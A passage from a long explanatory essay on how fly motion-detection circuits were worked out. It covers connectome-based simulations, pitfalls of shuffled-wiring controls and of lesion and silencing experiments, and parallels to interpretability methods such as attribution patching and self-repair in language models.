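The combined change of 26 millivolts exceeds the 16-millivolt sum of the separate changes, even though every part of the model is passive. Groschner and colleagues are right to call the result only "multiplication-like", because a true product would be zero whenever one factor was zero, and here excitation alone still raises the voltage by 12 millivolts.

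They also tested whether the operation matters to the fly. In normal T4 cells, the response to an edge moving 60° away from the preferred direction was 73% of the maximum. Without the receptor it was 90%, so the cells distinguished directions less well. Flies that lacked the receptor in T4 and T5 turned too much in response to bright edges, which agrees with the slight increase in turning that had once seemed to be evidence against the proposal. Unlike normal flies, they could not keep a dark bar in front of them better than chance.

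These results strongly support release from inhibition in T4, but they don't fully explain the earlier negative findings. Gruntman and colleagues flashed narrow bars, while Groschner and colleagues used wide moving edges, and the interaction may depend on the stimulus.

### Why this circuit gave way

Researchers had a quantitative algorithm before they looked for the cells, so they knew to look for two inputs from different places, a difference in timing and a nonlinear combination. They could also test the algorithm against the rival scheme with a measurement that could have favoured either. The algorithm remained useful even where it was wrong. T4 and T5 each have at least seven or eight types of input instead of two, and the subtraction happens in other cells, but researchers could recognise these as departures because they had a specific model to compare them with. Poggio credits Reichardt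 with the idea of studying behaviour, algorithm and circuit together, which is usually attributed to Marr.

Motion detection is also an unusually narrow function. An experimenter can change only the direction of a moving edge and tell at once whether the fly's response is correct. Researchers can combine recordings from equivalent cells across the repeated columns, and use genetic lines to return to the same cell type in every fly. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) checked a trained model of these cells against the physiological findings accumulated this way. Even with these advantages, researchers took 57 years to get from the algorithm to T4 and T5, and another nine to measure the change in resistance. Interpretability researchers can access every unit of a network immediately, but for most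 of what a language model does, nobody has a comparably precise algorithm to look for.

### What remains unexplained

T5 is less well understood than T4. Its input on the side that preferred motion reaches first releases acetylcholine, so T5 can't rely on a pause in glutamate's inhibition, as T4 does. Gruntman and colleagues found that stimuli on the other side cause a lasting drop in T5's voltage, although T5 has no inhibitory inputs that cover only a small part of the visual field. A loss of excitation may partly explain the drop. *The physiological basis for contrast opponency in motion computation in Drosophila* (Ramos-Traslosheros and Silies, 2021) showed that three of T5's inputs also carry information about increases in brightness, and that calcium in one of them, Tm9, falls when the light comes on.

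The circuit also contains feedback, although most models of it assume it is purely feedforward. In *Inhibitory columnar feedback neurons are involved in motion processing in Drosophila*, Henning, Ketkar and colleagues (2026) looked for inhibitory cells in fly lines that responded poorly to motion when some of their neurons were silenced. They repeatedly found C2, a cell that sends signals back towards the eye. Blocking C2 and its relative C3 made T4 and T5 less selective for direction. It also made T4 cells respond strongly when the whole visual field brightened, which they normally hardly do. Silencing C2 also made the responses of Mi1, one of T4's main inputs, larger and slower.

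C3 supplies only 2.2% of T4's synapses and C2 acts mainly through other cells, so a diagram of T4's strongest inputs would show little of their importance. Henning and colleagues also note an unresolved conflict between results on inhibition. Drugs that disrupt GABA signalling throughout the visual system abolish direction selectivity, yet removing the main GABA receptor from T5 alone barely reduces it. Inhibition earlier in the pathway might partly explain the difference.

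Flies also turn in response to a stationary pattern whose brightness repeatedly rises gradually and then drops sharply. The response depends heavily on T4 and T5, but the correlator's average output for any stationary pattern is zero, because ω is zero. Signals for opposite directions also inhibit each other at several successive stages, including in T4 and T5. *Multilevel visual motion opponency in Drosophila* (2023) suggests that this apparent redundancy may let each stage adjust the inhibition separately.

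The anatomical study *Eye structure shapes neuron function in Drosophila motion vision* (2025) relates the preferred directions of T4 cells to the hexagonal grid of facets in the eye, which helps explain how local detectors match the patterns of motion a fly sees as it moves. T4 cells that prefer upward motion receive the same types of input as those that prefer downward motion, but in the opposite order along the dendrite. *Population morphology implies a common developmental blueprint for Drosophila motion detectors* (2026) notes that nobody yet knows how these dendrites become asymmetric as the cells grow.

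## Simulations built on the fly's wiring diagram

Researchers worked out the fly's motion detector largely by recording from its cells, one type at a time. They could work faster by building a simulation from the wiring diagram, stimulating some neurons and seeing which others respond. But modellers have to supply the cell properties and synaptic strengths that the diagram omits. In one 2024 model, they used the same values for every neuron. In another, they set the values by training the simulated circuit on a task.

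### The same values for every neuron

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons from the FlyWire map. Each neuron rests at −52 millivolts and fires when its voltage reaches −45. A spike raises or lowers the voltage of each receiving neuron in proportion to the number of synapses between the two, with the sign predicted from the chemical the sender releases. The researchers took the other values from earlier studies and left only one free, the strength of a single synapse, which is the same throughout the brain. A spike arriving through ten excitatory synapses raises a neuron's voltage by only about 0.4 of the 7 millivolts it needs to fire from rest, so activity spreads only where many inputs arrive close together.

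They stimulated the neurons that taste sugar and watched MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the largest part of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. MN9 fired, and the activity stayed within a small part of the brain, with only 455 neurons responding even when the sugar neurons fired 200 times per second. Earlier experiments had found ten cell types that respond to sugar and can make a fly extend its proboscis. In the simulation, all ten responded to sugar and eight could activate MN9. Flies need five of these types for a normal response to sugar, and the model identified three of the five.

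For a broader test, Shiu and colleagues used light to activate 106 cell types in living flies, one type at a time.

| | Flies extended the proboscis | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 95% of these cell types, but a rule that always predicted "no extension" would have been right about 87%. More impressively, ten of the 11 types it predicted would trigger proboscis extension did so. The result also depends on how fast the simulated cells fire, since these predictions used 50 spikes per second and raising the rate to 200 added five false alarms. Across all the experiments, 91% of the model's 164 predictions matched the results, or 84% without this screen.

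Some of the correct predictions could not have come from counting direct connections. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae, JO-CE and JO-F, connect to aBN1, a neuron that triggers grooming. JO-CE makes 103 synapses onto aBN1 and JO-F makes 78, but only JO-CE strongly activated it in the simulation, and calcium imaging in flies confirmed this. JO-F also excites three neurons that probably inhibit aBN1. Silencing these three in the simulation let JO-F activate aBN1, though nobody had tried this in a fly.

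The model also predicted that taste neurons called Ir94e would inhibit extension of the proboscis but, unlike bitter-sensing neurons, would not stop the response to strong sugar. Both predictions held in flies. The results contradicted other researchers' suggestion that these neurons attract flies to low concentrations of salt.

The failures mostly involved inhibition and neuromodulation. Simulated neurons are silent until something excites them, so inhibiting one usually has no effect. In real flies, activating the cell type Phantom makes the fly extend its proboscis. Phantom probably inhibits a second type, which inhibits a third type that drives MN9. Shiu and colleagues suspect that Phantom works by releasing the third type from inhibition. This can't happen in the simulation, because the second type is already silent. The cell type Usnea also matters more in real flies than it did in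 the simulation, and its effect on feeding seems to require a peptide.

### Values learned from a task

Lappalainen and colleagues modelled a much smaller part of the brain, 64 cell types in the visual system, but let properties differ between types. They repeated the wiring over a grid of 721 columns, which produced 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. Cells of the same type share a resting voltage and a time constant, which determines how quickly they respond. Connections between the same two types share a strength per synapse, so the model had only 734 values to learn.

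The training task was to estimate optic flow, the direction and speed of motion at each point of an image, in clips from an animated film. A second trained network, the decoder, turned the simulated cells' activity into an estimate. The decoder received only their current activity, so the fly circuit had to carry information about earlier frames.

Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 models from different starting values, without using any recordings from flies, and focused on the ten that performed best. Physiologists already knew whether 32 of the cell types respond more to increases or decreases in brightness, and the models' median prediction was correct for all 32. As in flies, T4 cells became selective for the direction of moving bright edges and T5 cells for that of dark edges, while the cells that provide their input did not prefer a direction.

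When Lappalainen and colleagues kept the full wiring but chose the 734 values at random instead of training them, the models predicted direction selectivity poorly but still predicted the preference for light or dark well. The signs of the connections were enough to predict that preference, while direction selectivity also depended on learned timing and strengths. A correct prediction doesn't mean that the model uses the fly's exact mechanism. Its cells only add up their inputs, so they can't reproduce the change in electrical resistance that Groschner and colleagues measured in T4 cells.

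The 50 models did not all find the same solution. The subtype T4c, which prefers upward motion in the fly, behaved in three ways:

| T4c in the model | Average error on the task |
|---|---|
| Prefers upward motion | 5.297 |
| Prefers downward motion | 5.316 |
| No preferred direction | 5.357 |

The correct models performed best, but only 0.4% better than those with the opposite preference. The preference reversed because of two inputs, Mi4 and Mi9, which contact T4 on opposite sides. In flies, Mi4 responds to light and Mi9 to dark, but the downward-preferring models had these responses swapped. Recording from either cell in a fly would therefore rule out the wrong group of models.

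Results from the best ten models also make the whole set look more accurate than it is. Dhawan checked the preferred directions of all eight T4 and T5 subtypes in all 50 models and found that 190 of 400 were within 45° of the fly's, compared with about 100 expected from random directions. In the best ten models, 51 of 80 met that standard. Lappalainen and colleagues found that models that performed better tended to have more realistic tuning (a correlation of 0.60), and suggested ranking models by their error. But Karaneen and colleagues, whose 2026 work Dhawan cites, retrained the models and found that, among those that performed similarly, performance did not reliably show which ones matched experiments.

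### What the wiring leaves open

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) developed a general theory of this ambiguity in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*. In their setup, a "student" network learns to reproduce the activity of a "teacher" network that stands in for the brain. *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, a fuller account, explains that the student has exactly the teacher's wiring but different cell and synapse properties. For networks that perform a particular task, the wiring was often not enough to determine the activity. According to Dhawan's summary of the theory, however, recordings from a small, well-chosen set of neurons can remove the ambiguity.

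A chain of three neurons shows why a few recordings can help so much. Suppose A excites B and B excites C, and C must have an activity of 6 when A has an activity of 1. B could double its input and C triple it, or the reverse. The wiring and the output are the same in both cases. Recording an activity of 2 in B would show that B doubles its input and C triples it. The choice of neuron matters, because recording only from a neuron that C excites would not tell the two cases apart.

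Sparse wiring also reduces the ambiguity, because there are fewer strengths to guess. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this with artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. They trained a copy of each network on the same task, giving it the original's connections but not their strengths. When 10% of the possible connections existed, the responses of units in the copy had a median correlation of 0.85 with those in the original. At 80%, the correlation fell to 0.38. If the copy also started with a rough estimate of each strength, the correlation stayed above 0.9 at any density. Most possible connections in the fly are absent, and synapse counts give some information about strength. These two facts may explain why the visual model worked as well as it did.

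### Ablation and attribution patching in the trained fly model

Interpretability researchers can study the trained model like any other neural network because, unlike in a fly, they have access to every weight and activation. Dhawan did this in *FlyHack*, an October 2026 preprint. He first asked whether the model's behaviour reveals anything about its wiring. For comparison, he trained convolutional networks, a standard type of image-processing network, on the same task.

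Both kinds of network showed reverse-phi, the backward motion illusion, but only under some conditions. At one combination of speed and stripe width, 46 of the 50 fly models showed it, while at another combination only three did. For the stationary patterns that make flies turn, three of the 50 fly models met the criterion, but none met it when the pattern's polarity was flipped as well. No convolutional network met it. The comparison can't isolate the effect of wiring because the two kinds of network also differ in their feedback, decoders and training.

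Dhawan then ablated each of the 604 connection types in turn, in ten models. He compared the effects with estimates from attribution patching, a faster method that interpretability researchers use when a network has too many parts to test one by one. The method estimates each effect by multiplying the planned change in a connection's signal by the slope of the output with respect to that signal.

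The results depended on what replaced the missing signal. Suppose connection A carries a signal of 5 during the test and 4 on average, connection B carries 2 during the test and 0 on average, and a one-unit change in either signal changes the output by one unit. Setting each signal to zero in turn changes the output by 5 for A and 2 for B, so A looks more important. Replacing each with its average instead changes the output by 1 for A and 2 for B, so B looks more important.

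Dhawan replaced signals with averages from other films and measured the effects. Attribution patching designed for that replacement correlated with the measured effects at 0.87. The version designed for setting signals to zero correlated at only 0.13, though it still ranked most of the important connections highly. For interpretability, this means that an effect size is meaningful only together with the intervention that produced it.

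Dhawan searched for small sets of connections that reproduced the model's behaviour when he replaced every other connection's signal with its average over the same film. He found such a set in 16 of 20 cases, typically with four or five connections. But only three of these sets contained any path from the eye to the decoder. The others could not have worked on their own, and reproduced the behaviour because the averages carried information about the film. When he set the other signals to zero instead, none of the searches found a sufficient set of up to 60 connections.

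He also looked for small sets of cell types that could preserve direction selectivity. To avoid relying on the decoder, he measured T4 and T5 directly. A set passed if at least six of their eight subtypes kept half of their selectivity and roughly the same preferred direction as in the full model. He started with the photoreceptors, the next layer of cells, and T4 and T5, then added the most helpful type at each step, up to 15.

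The search succeeded in 25 of the 50 models, after a median of seven additions. Mi1 appeared in every successful set, but much of the rest varied. The 32-type motion pathway that anatomists would draw met the criterion in only four models. Failure doesn't prove that no small set exists, since the search never reconsidered its earlier choices. The criterion was also lenient about response size. When Dhawan added a size limit for six of the successful sets, only two still passed.

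Silencing T4 and T5 also had different effects across models. In 40 models the decoder then got at most two of eight clips right, but in two models it still got six right. An explanation of one trained model may therefore not apply to another with the same wiring, let alone to the fly. The failures are also hard to interpret, because T4 and T5 supply eight of the decoder's 34 inputs.

### Real wiring against shuffled wiring

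Many modellers try to show that wiring matters by shuffling it and checking whether the model gets worse. The shuffled network is a null model, a comparison system without the structure of interest. In Shiu and colleagues' simulations, sugar neurons activated MN9 every time with the real wiring, but in only one of 100 simulations with shuffled connection strengths. In the November 2026 preprint *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, Liu argues that such comparisons can be unfair because modellers choose the unknown cell and synapse properties to make the real wiring work.

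Suppose two wirings are equally good, and each succeeds with a random half of the possible parameter values. A modeller who keeps only the values that work for the real wiring will see it succeed every time and the other wiring only half the time. To measure this bias, Liu labelled one shuffled network "real" and compared it with others shuffled in the same way. The "real" network scored higher in all six kinds of test, by 0.015 to 0.184 on scales where 1 is perfect, although in one the difference could have been due to chance. In one test of the heading circuit, this bias accounted for almost half of the real wiring's apparent advantage.

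Liu compared three protocols. P1 tunes the unknown values on the real wiring and reuses them for the shuffled wiring. P2 tunes each wiring separately and compares their best results. P3 does the same but allows only values consistent with independent measurements. The table gives the real wiring's advantage in three circuits.

| Claim about the real wiring | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output wiring of the mushroom body improves learning | +0.09 | +0.09 | −0.09 |
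| Separate dopamine pathways for reward and punishment improve learning | +0.22 | +0.40 | +0.22 |
| The heading circuit's wiring maintains its bump of activity | +0.72 | about +0.6 | no data |

The first claim reversed because of one unmeasured quantity. In the mushroom body, each smell activates a small group of Kenyon cells, which connect to output neurons, and dopamine changes these connections during learning. Kenyon cells come in several subtypes, and the unmeasured quantity was the share of active cells that belonged to the α′β′ subtype. As this share rose, the model with the real wiring learned worse, while a shuffled version that mixed the subtypes was unaffected. Tuning the model until it learned therefore favoured a low share.

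But α′β′ cells are the most excitable subtype, so they should make up more of the active cells than their 17.7% share of all Kenyon cells. When their share of the active cells was above 17.7%, the shuffled wiring did better than the real wiring. Recent imaging suggests the share is about 44%, and at that level the real wiring met Liu's standard for learning with only one of 120 sets of values. Because flies do learn smells, Liu concludes that the model is missing something rather than that the fly's wiring is bad.

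The dopamine result held under all three protocols, and the heading result held under the two that Liu could apply. The real wiring maintained a bump of activity in 42% of 400 sets of parameter values, whereas two kinds of thoroughly rewired circuit never did.

Liu also rotated every connection in Lappalainen and colleagues' model by 180°. The rotated wiring should be almost as good as the original, because it handles rotated films just as the original handles normal ones. With a suitable decoder, its error came within about 0.07 of the original's. But Liu also tested it with the original decoder, which decodes the rotated network's signals as motion in the wrong direction. In all 50 models, the rotated wiring then did worse than a wiring with scrambled spatial patterns. It still ranked lower after 20,000 further training steps in all five models tested. Retraining a shuffled network for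 a limited time therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

Shiu and colleagues' shuffling test resembles P1, because the shuffled networks used the synaptic strength chosen for the real wiring. More of the shuffled networks might have activated MN9 at a higher strength. The researchers' correct predictions about particular cells in living flies are better evidence than the shuffling test, because a poorly chosen null model can't produce them.

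Some properties depend only on rough features of the wiring. Therianos (2026), in *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome*, simulated a fly larva's brain without tuning individual neurons. He compared it with 1,000 rewired versions in which each neuron kept the same number of partners. A measure of how strongly the network amplifies activity was almost the same, at 1.325 for the real wiring and an average of 1.309 for the rewired versions. But when only a few neurons received input, activity spread to a fifth of the real network and two-thirds of the rewired ones. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) reports a similar contrast in the adult fly. Activity spread gradually through the real wiring, but in the least constrained shuffles nearly all neurons were active by the second step.

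### Fly brains that "play" video games

In 2026, people outside neuroscience began building on these models. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company Eon Systems had connected a simulated brain to a virtual body. Eon released code for the brain, which was based on Shiu and colleagues' model, but not for its connection to the body. The connection was the new part, and outsiders need its code to judge how much of the body's movement came from the brain model.

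After the release of the male fly's wiring diagram, videos appeared online of simulated fly brains playing Doom, Minecraft and the rhythm game Beat Saber. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations whose code he could find. Most did not show a complete path from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly made little use of what it saw, and its creator said it was overtrained on one song and could not play others. Mineault wrote that "the connectome is beside the point" in other projects, which trained a flexible network on top of the connectome or adjusted the connectome's own weights.

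A trained decoder can play such a game even if the fly's wiring contributes nothing. Suppose a song has 200 notes, and the simulated brain is in a different state at each one. The decoder can learn which movement to make for each state, regardless of what the states mean or how the brain produced them. A simulated brain with shuffled wiring, or even a clock, could therefore replace the connectome. To show that the wiring contributes, the builder would have to train a new decoder on a shuffled brain and find that it plays worse.

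Lappalainen and colleagues needed similar checks because their decoder has 7,427 trained parameters, ten times as many as their fly circuit. The decoder alone and a decoder trained on circuits with random parameters both performed worse than the full model. These controls show that the trained circuit helps, but they don't show that its wiring is better than another wiring trained equally well.

Interpretability researchers face the same problem with probes. If a probe correctly identifies the grammatical role of each word from a language model's activations, either the model or the probe may have computed those roles. The activations may encode only the words and their order, and a flexible probe with enough training examples could learn to infer the roles from those. A linear probe is less able to do this because it can only compute weighted sums. Researchers can also train the same probe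 on the raw input or on the activations of an untrained network of the same design, and attribute to the model only the improvement over those results.

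## Lesions, silencing and stimulation as causal tests

Experimenters interfere with a circuit's cells to find out whether the circuit uses the signals those cells carry. Silencing or destroying the cells tests whether they are necessary, meaning that the behaviour fails without them. Stimulating them tests whether they are sufficient, meaning that their activity can produce the behaviour or at least push it in a predictable direction.

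### Two pathways to one movement

Suppose two pathways connect a sensation to a movement. In some circuits either pathway alone can trigger the movement, while in others the movement needs both.

| Experiment | Either pathway is enough | Both pathways are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Silence X | Movement survives | Movement fails |
| Silence Y | Movement survives | Movement fails |
| Silence X and Y | Movement fails | Movement fails |
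| Stimulate X alone | Movement occurs | No movement |
| Stimulate Y alone | Movement occurs | No movement |

If either of two pathways is enough to produce a movement, silencing them one at a time makes both look unnecessary. Stimulating them one at a time is misleading when the movement needs both, because each then looks ineffective. Only silencing or stimulating them together reveals how they combine, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of parts. Ten parts have 45 pairs and 1,023 groups of any size.

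The primate brain has a pair of pathways like this for moving the eyes. The frontal eye field, in the cortex, and the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, both connect directly to the brainstem circuits that drive the movement, and stimulating either one quickly moves the eyes. According to *Methods matter*, a primer on lesion methods, destroying one causes only a temporary deficit, while destroying both causes a lasting one. The table would predict no deficit after a single lesion. The surviving pathway evidently needs time to take over, so the result depends on when the experimenter tests the animal.

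### When silencing does more harm than a lesion

*Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) showed that temporary silencing can also be misleading, even though it gives the brain little time to adapt. The researchers silenced two brain areas that earlier lesion studies had found unnecessary for a learned skill.

In one experiment, rats learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, and each developed its own precise sequence of paw movements. After losing their motor cortex, rats could still perform their sequence when first tested 5 to 10 days later. But when Otchy and colleagues injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into the motor cortex of trained rats, the rats performed much worse. In one rat that underwent both procedures, a low dose of muscimol severely disrupted movement. A later lesion covered far more tissue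 than the drug had, but it had no effect when experimenters tested the rat 10 days afterward.

Experiments on zebra finches gave the same contradictory results. The birds' courtship song depends on an area called HVC, which researchers believe generates the song's timing. Another area, Nif, sends HVC excitatory signals. Finches with a destroyed Nif sang almost normally when they resumed singing two days after surgery. Finches whose Nif was silenced with an injected drug usually sang within 20 minutes, but produced variable, unstructured sounds like those of young birds just starting to learn. Adults without a working HVC make similar sounds, which suggested that silencing Nif had disrupted HVC. The drug probably hadn't leaked into HVC, because injections just above Nif, closer to HVC, did not affect the song.

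Otchy and colleagues then used an electric current to destroy Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC. In the four birds with the most complete lesions, HVC's spontaneous activity dropped at once and recovered over the following hours. By the second day the song was back to normal, and HVC's activity during singing had regained its earlier pattern.

They explained the recovery with a model in which HVC is a chain of neurons, each triggering the next. Suppose a neuron needs an input of 10 to fire and receives 8 from the previous neuron and 3 from Nif. Without Nif it receives only 8, and the song stops. If the neuron gradually becomes more excitable, so that an input of 7 is enough, the song returns. Nif didn't determine what this neuron contributed to the song, but its sudden loss stopped the neuron from firing. The model predicted that songs would run slowly and end early just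 after a lesion, and the lesioned birds' songs did both.

Otchy and colleagues call an area's role permissive if a behaviour requires the area's activity at that moment but no information from it. An instructive area supplies information or a computation that the rest of the system lacks. Silencing either kind of area can disrupt a behaviour.

A lesion doesn't always distinguish the two either. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* points out that an animal may recover because the area was never directly involved or because another area learned to perform its function. Otchy and colleagues could largely rule out relearning because the rats had no practice between the lesion and the test, and the finches whose Nif they had destroyed on both sides sang normally as soon as they resumed singing.

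### Decision signals and decisions

Silencing an area can also have little effect on a behaviour even when the area's activity seems closely related to it. Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, compared two such areas in monkeys that watched a moving pattern and then looked at one of two targets to report its direction. Neurons in the middle temporal area (MT) respond to the direction of motion. Neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) gradually increase or decrease their firing as evidence for one of the targets builds up, so LIP had been a leading candidate for where the brain forms the decision.

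Katz and colleagues calculated each neuron's choice probability, which is the probability that the neuron fires more on a trial ending in one choice than on a trial with the same stimulus ending in the other. A value of 0.5 means the neuron's activity is unrelated to the choice. They then silenced each area with muscimol.

| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Average choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Silencing sessions | 6 | 21 |
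| Loss of sensitivity to motion | 68.5% | 3.7%, not statistically significant |

The monkeys could still judge motion even though the drug had worked in LIP. Electrode recordings showed that the neurons were silent, and when the monkeys could choose freely between two remembered targets, they chose the one on the affected side less often and looked at it less accurately.

The area with the weaker signal can matter more to a decision. Suppose a decision depends on the summed activity of 100 independent, equally variable neurons. Each neuron's correlation with the sum is only 0.1, yet silencing all of them destroys the decision. If another area only receives a copy of the sum, its correlation is 1, but silencing it doesn't affect the decision. Katz and colleagues suggest that LIP's signals may come from feedback or result from the monkeys' long training.

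Six years later, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, found that silencing LIP did affect decisions. They mapped the part of LIP with the relevant neurons and silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue as Katz and colleagues. During the first 100 trials, all four monkeys chose the side opposite the silenced area less often. In sessions with a clear bias, they were initially right on only about 60% of trials when the evidence favoured that side, compared with 80 to 100% when it favoured the other. The bias faded over a few hundred trials and had almost disappeared by trial 500, although LIP was still silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, the bias was also weaker in later sessions.

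The monkeys must have compensated with other neurons, so an average over a long session could hide most of LIP's contribution. This doesn't fully explain the earlier result, because Katz and colleagues looked for changes during and between sessions and found none. Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the smaller injections spared some of the relevant neurons, which could have compensated faster. They also suggest that the more conspicuous motion in the earlier experiment may have given the monkeys less reason to accumulate evidence.

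Larger injections may spread the drug into neighbouring areas. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* describes the choice of injection size as a trade-off. Silencing too little tissue can make an area look unimportant, while silencing too much can lead researchers to attribute its neighbours' functions to it.

*Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* compares choice probability before and after experimenters silence the spikes in an area, to separate signals that influence the choice from signals that only accompany it.

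### Silencing one hemisphere or both

In *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, Li, Daie and colleagues (2016) tested directly for redundancy by silencing the premotor cortex on one side of the brain or on both. Mice had to remember a planned movement during a short delay, and activity in the premotor cortex of each hemisphere predicted the movement. When the researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity deviated but quickly returned to the pattern for the planned movement. When they silenced both sides, the pattern didn't return before the delay ended.

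Hu and colleagues use this experiment to show how several interventions can reveal a circuit's organisation. The results fit a circuit in which the two hemispheres are partly redundant modules, each able to restore the other's activity. A hemisphere with only its own memory of the plan could not have recovered it after being silenced, and if each hemisphere had depended continuously on the other, silencing one should have disrupted both. Later experiments found that the arrangement varies between mice, and that silencing one hemisphere did not always affect the other.

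### Double dissociation

Damage can impair a behaviour for trivial reasons, such as making the animal less alert. Testing a second task helps to rule these out. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes a monkey that judged the direction of a cloud of dots, some moving together and the rest at random. After a small lesion in MT, the monkey needed three to eight times as many dots moving together to judge their direction. It performed as well as before when the dots appeared on the unaffected side of its visual field, and it could still judge the orientation of a faint, stationary grating.

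The lesion therefore affected motion judgements but not the detection of contrast. Motion judgements might still simply be more fragile, so that any damage to the visual system would affect them first. Ruling this out requires a double dissociation, in which a second lesion, in a different place, impairs judgements of the grating but not of motion. If motion judgements were simply more fragile, the second lesion would impair them too.

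A double dissociation does not show that each part is devoted to one task. Suppose units X and Y both have an activity of 1. Task A succeeds when 2X + Y is at least 2, and task B succeeds when X + 2Y is at least 2.

| Condition | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3, succeeds | 3, succeeds |
| X removed | 1, fails | 2, succeeds |
| Y removed | 2, succeeds | 1, fails |

This is a perfect double dissociation, although both units contribute to both tasks. Calling X the "task A unit" would be the same mistake as calling a transistor the "Donkey Kong transistor". The result shows only that the tasks depend on the units to different degrees.

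### Stimulating motion-sensitive neurons

The MT lesion also left open the possibility, which Newsome and colleagues considered, that MT only supplied a steady drive to some other area that contained the real direction signals. Otchy and colleagues would call that role permissive.

Recordings showed that MT had the necessary information. For 76% of 60 neurons, an observer using only that neuron and an imaginary one with the opposite preference would have needed between half and twice as much coherent motion as the monkey to judge direction equally well. To test whether the monkey used this information, Newsome and colleagues stimulated the neurons. MT is well suited to this experiment because neighbouring neurons prefer similar directions, so a small current mostly activates cells with the same preference. If MT supplied only a steady drive, there would be no reason for stimulation to shift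 the monkey's judgements towards the direction those cells prefer.

The experimenters passed a current of 10 microamps through an electrode while the dots were visible, on a randomly chosen half of the trials. Stimulation had a statistically significant effect at 30 of the 62 sites tested in three monkeys, and at 29 of those 30 it biased the monkey's choices towards the direction that the stimulated neurons preferred.

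They measured the effect of stimulation by finding what change in the dots would have had the same influence. Stimulation was equivalent to making another 7.7% of the dots move in the preferred direction in one experiment, and another 20.1% in a second. These are large effects for such a small current. For comparison, a monkey in one recording session judged direction correctly on 82% of trials when only 6.1% of the dots moved together.

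The current probably did not just trigger an eye movement. The preferred direction varied from site to site, and so did the position of the target the monkey had to look at. In one case, stimulating two sites only 250 micrometres apart biased the monkey in opposite directions. The effect also largely or completely disappeared when the dots were outside the part of the visual field that the stimulated neurons covered.

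The lesion, recordings and stimulation make a much better case together than any one does alone. They show that MT neurons carry direction signals and that these signals influence judgements of motion. But other areas also contribute. Monkeys recovered from small MT lesions within a week of daily practice, and part of the deficit disappeared even after a complete lesion on one side. Newsome and colleagues had also chosen a display that suited MT and was of little use to other mechanisms.

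### Unintended effects of stimulation

Electrical stimulation can activate neurons outside the targeted circuit. Earlier measurements suggested that a current of 10 microamps directly activates neurons within about 85 micrometres of the electrode's tip. But Newsome and colleagues could check neurons' preferred directions only along the electrode's path, and they thought it almost certain that they sometimes stimulated neighbours with other preferences. Activity can then spread further through synapses.

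Electric current also excites fibres of passage, which are axons that run past the electrode between other areas. A spike that starts partway along an axon travels in both directions, so it can also reach the axon's own cell body and that cell's other targets. Katz and colleagues raise this concern about an earlier experiment in which stimulating LIP influenced monkeys' decisions. Lesions can have the same problem. *A robust role for motor cortex* explains that knife cuts and burns may destroy passing fibres, whereas some neurotoxins kill cell bodies and leave the fibres intact. Muscimol also spares passing fibres.

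Using optogenetics to silence chosen neurons can also change the activity of others. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes an experiment by Trouche and colleagues, who tagged the 6% of cells in CA1, part of the hippocampus, that had been active while an animal was in a place it associated with cocaine. When they later inhibited these cells with light, other CA1 cells that had been quiet became active and formed a different map of the place, and the animal stopped preferring it. The lost preference therefore doesn't show the effect of removing the tagged cells alone, because other cells had become active in their place.

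Stimulation can also create patterns of activity that the brain never produces. Suppose neurons A and B always fire at equal rates, and a third neuron responds only when A fires much faster than B, so it is normally silent. If an experimenter stimulates A alone, the third neuron fires, and an attached muscle may twitch. A caused the twitch, but the animal never uses A this way. In their 2017 article *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code*, Jazayeri and Afraz argued that experiments should take account of the patterns a population naturally produces, since the effects of other patterns may reveal little about how the population normally works.

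### Compensation in language models

Language models can also compensate when researchers ablate parts of them. Hu and colleagues compare the finch experiments with work by Rushing and Nanda (2024), who removed individual attention heads. Later components often made up for part of the loss, an effect interpretability researchers call self-repair.

Suppose a head contributes 3 to the score of the correct word, and a later backup component contributes whatever is needed to bring the score up to 3. With the head intact, the backup contributes nothing. When a researcher ablates the head, the backup contributes 3, so the output doesn't change and the head looks irrelevant. If the researcher holds the backup at its original value of 0 while ablating the head, the score falls to 0. The head therefore has a direct effect of 3 and a total effect of 0. Both effects are easy to measure in a network,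 but not in a brain.

The trained weights stay the same during such a test, so self-repair doesn't require learning or the days of adaptation seen in HVC. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several families of models, but it was usually incomplete, varied greatly between texts and sometimes overcorrected.

Part of this recovery comes from layer normalisation, an ordinary operation that rescales the activations according to their overall size before the model produces its output. Suppose the final activations are 6 and 8, and the output is the first divided by the length of the pair, √(6² + 8²) = 10, which gives 0.6. Removing a head that contributed 3 to the first activation and 1 to the second leaves 3 and 7. If the divisor stayed at 10, the output would fall to 0.3. But the length also drops, to about 7.6, so the output is 0.39 and almost a third of the loss is restored. Rushing and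 Nanda reported that this mechanism could restore up to 30% of a head's direct effect. It is not a backup in any useful sense, because the rescaling enlarges everything left in the activations.

### The choice of replacement and measure

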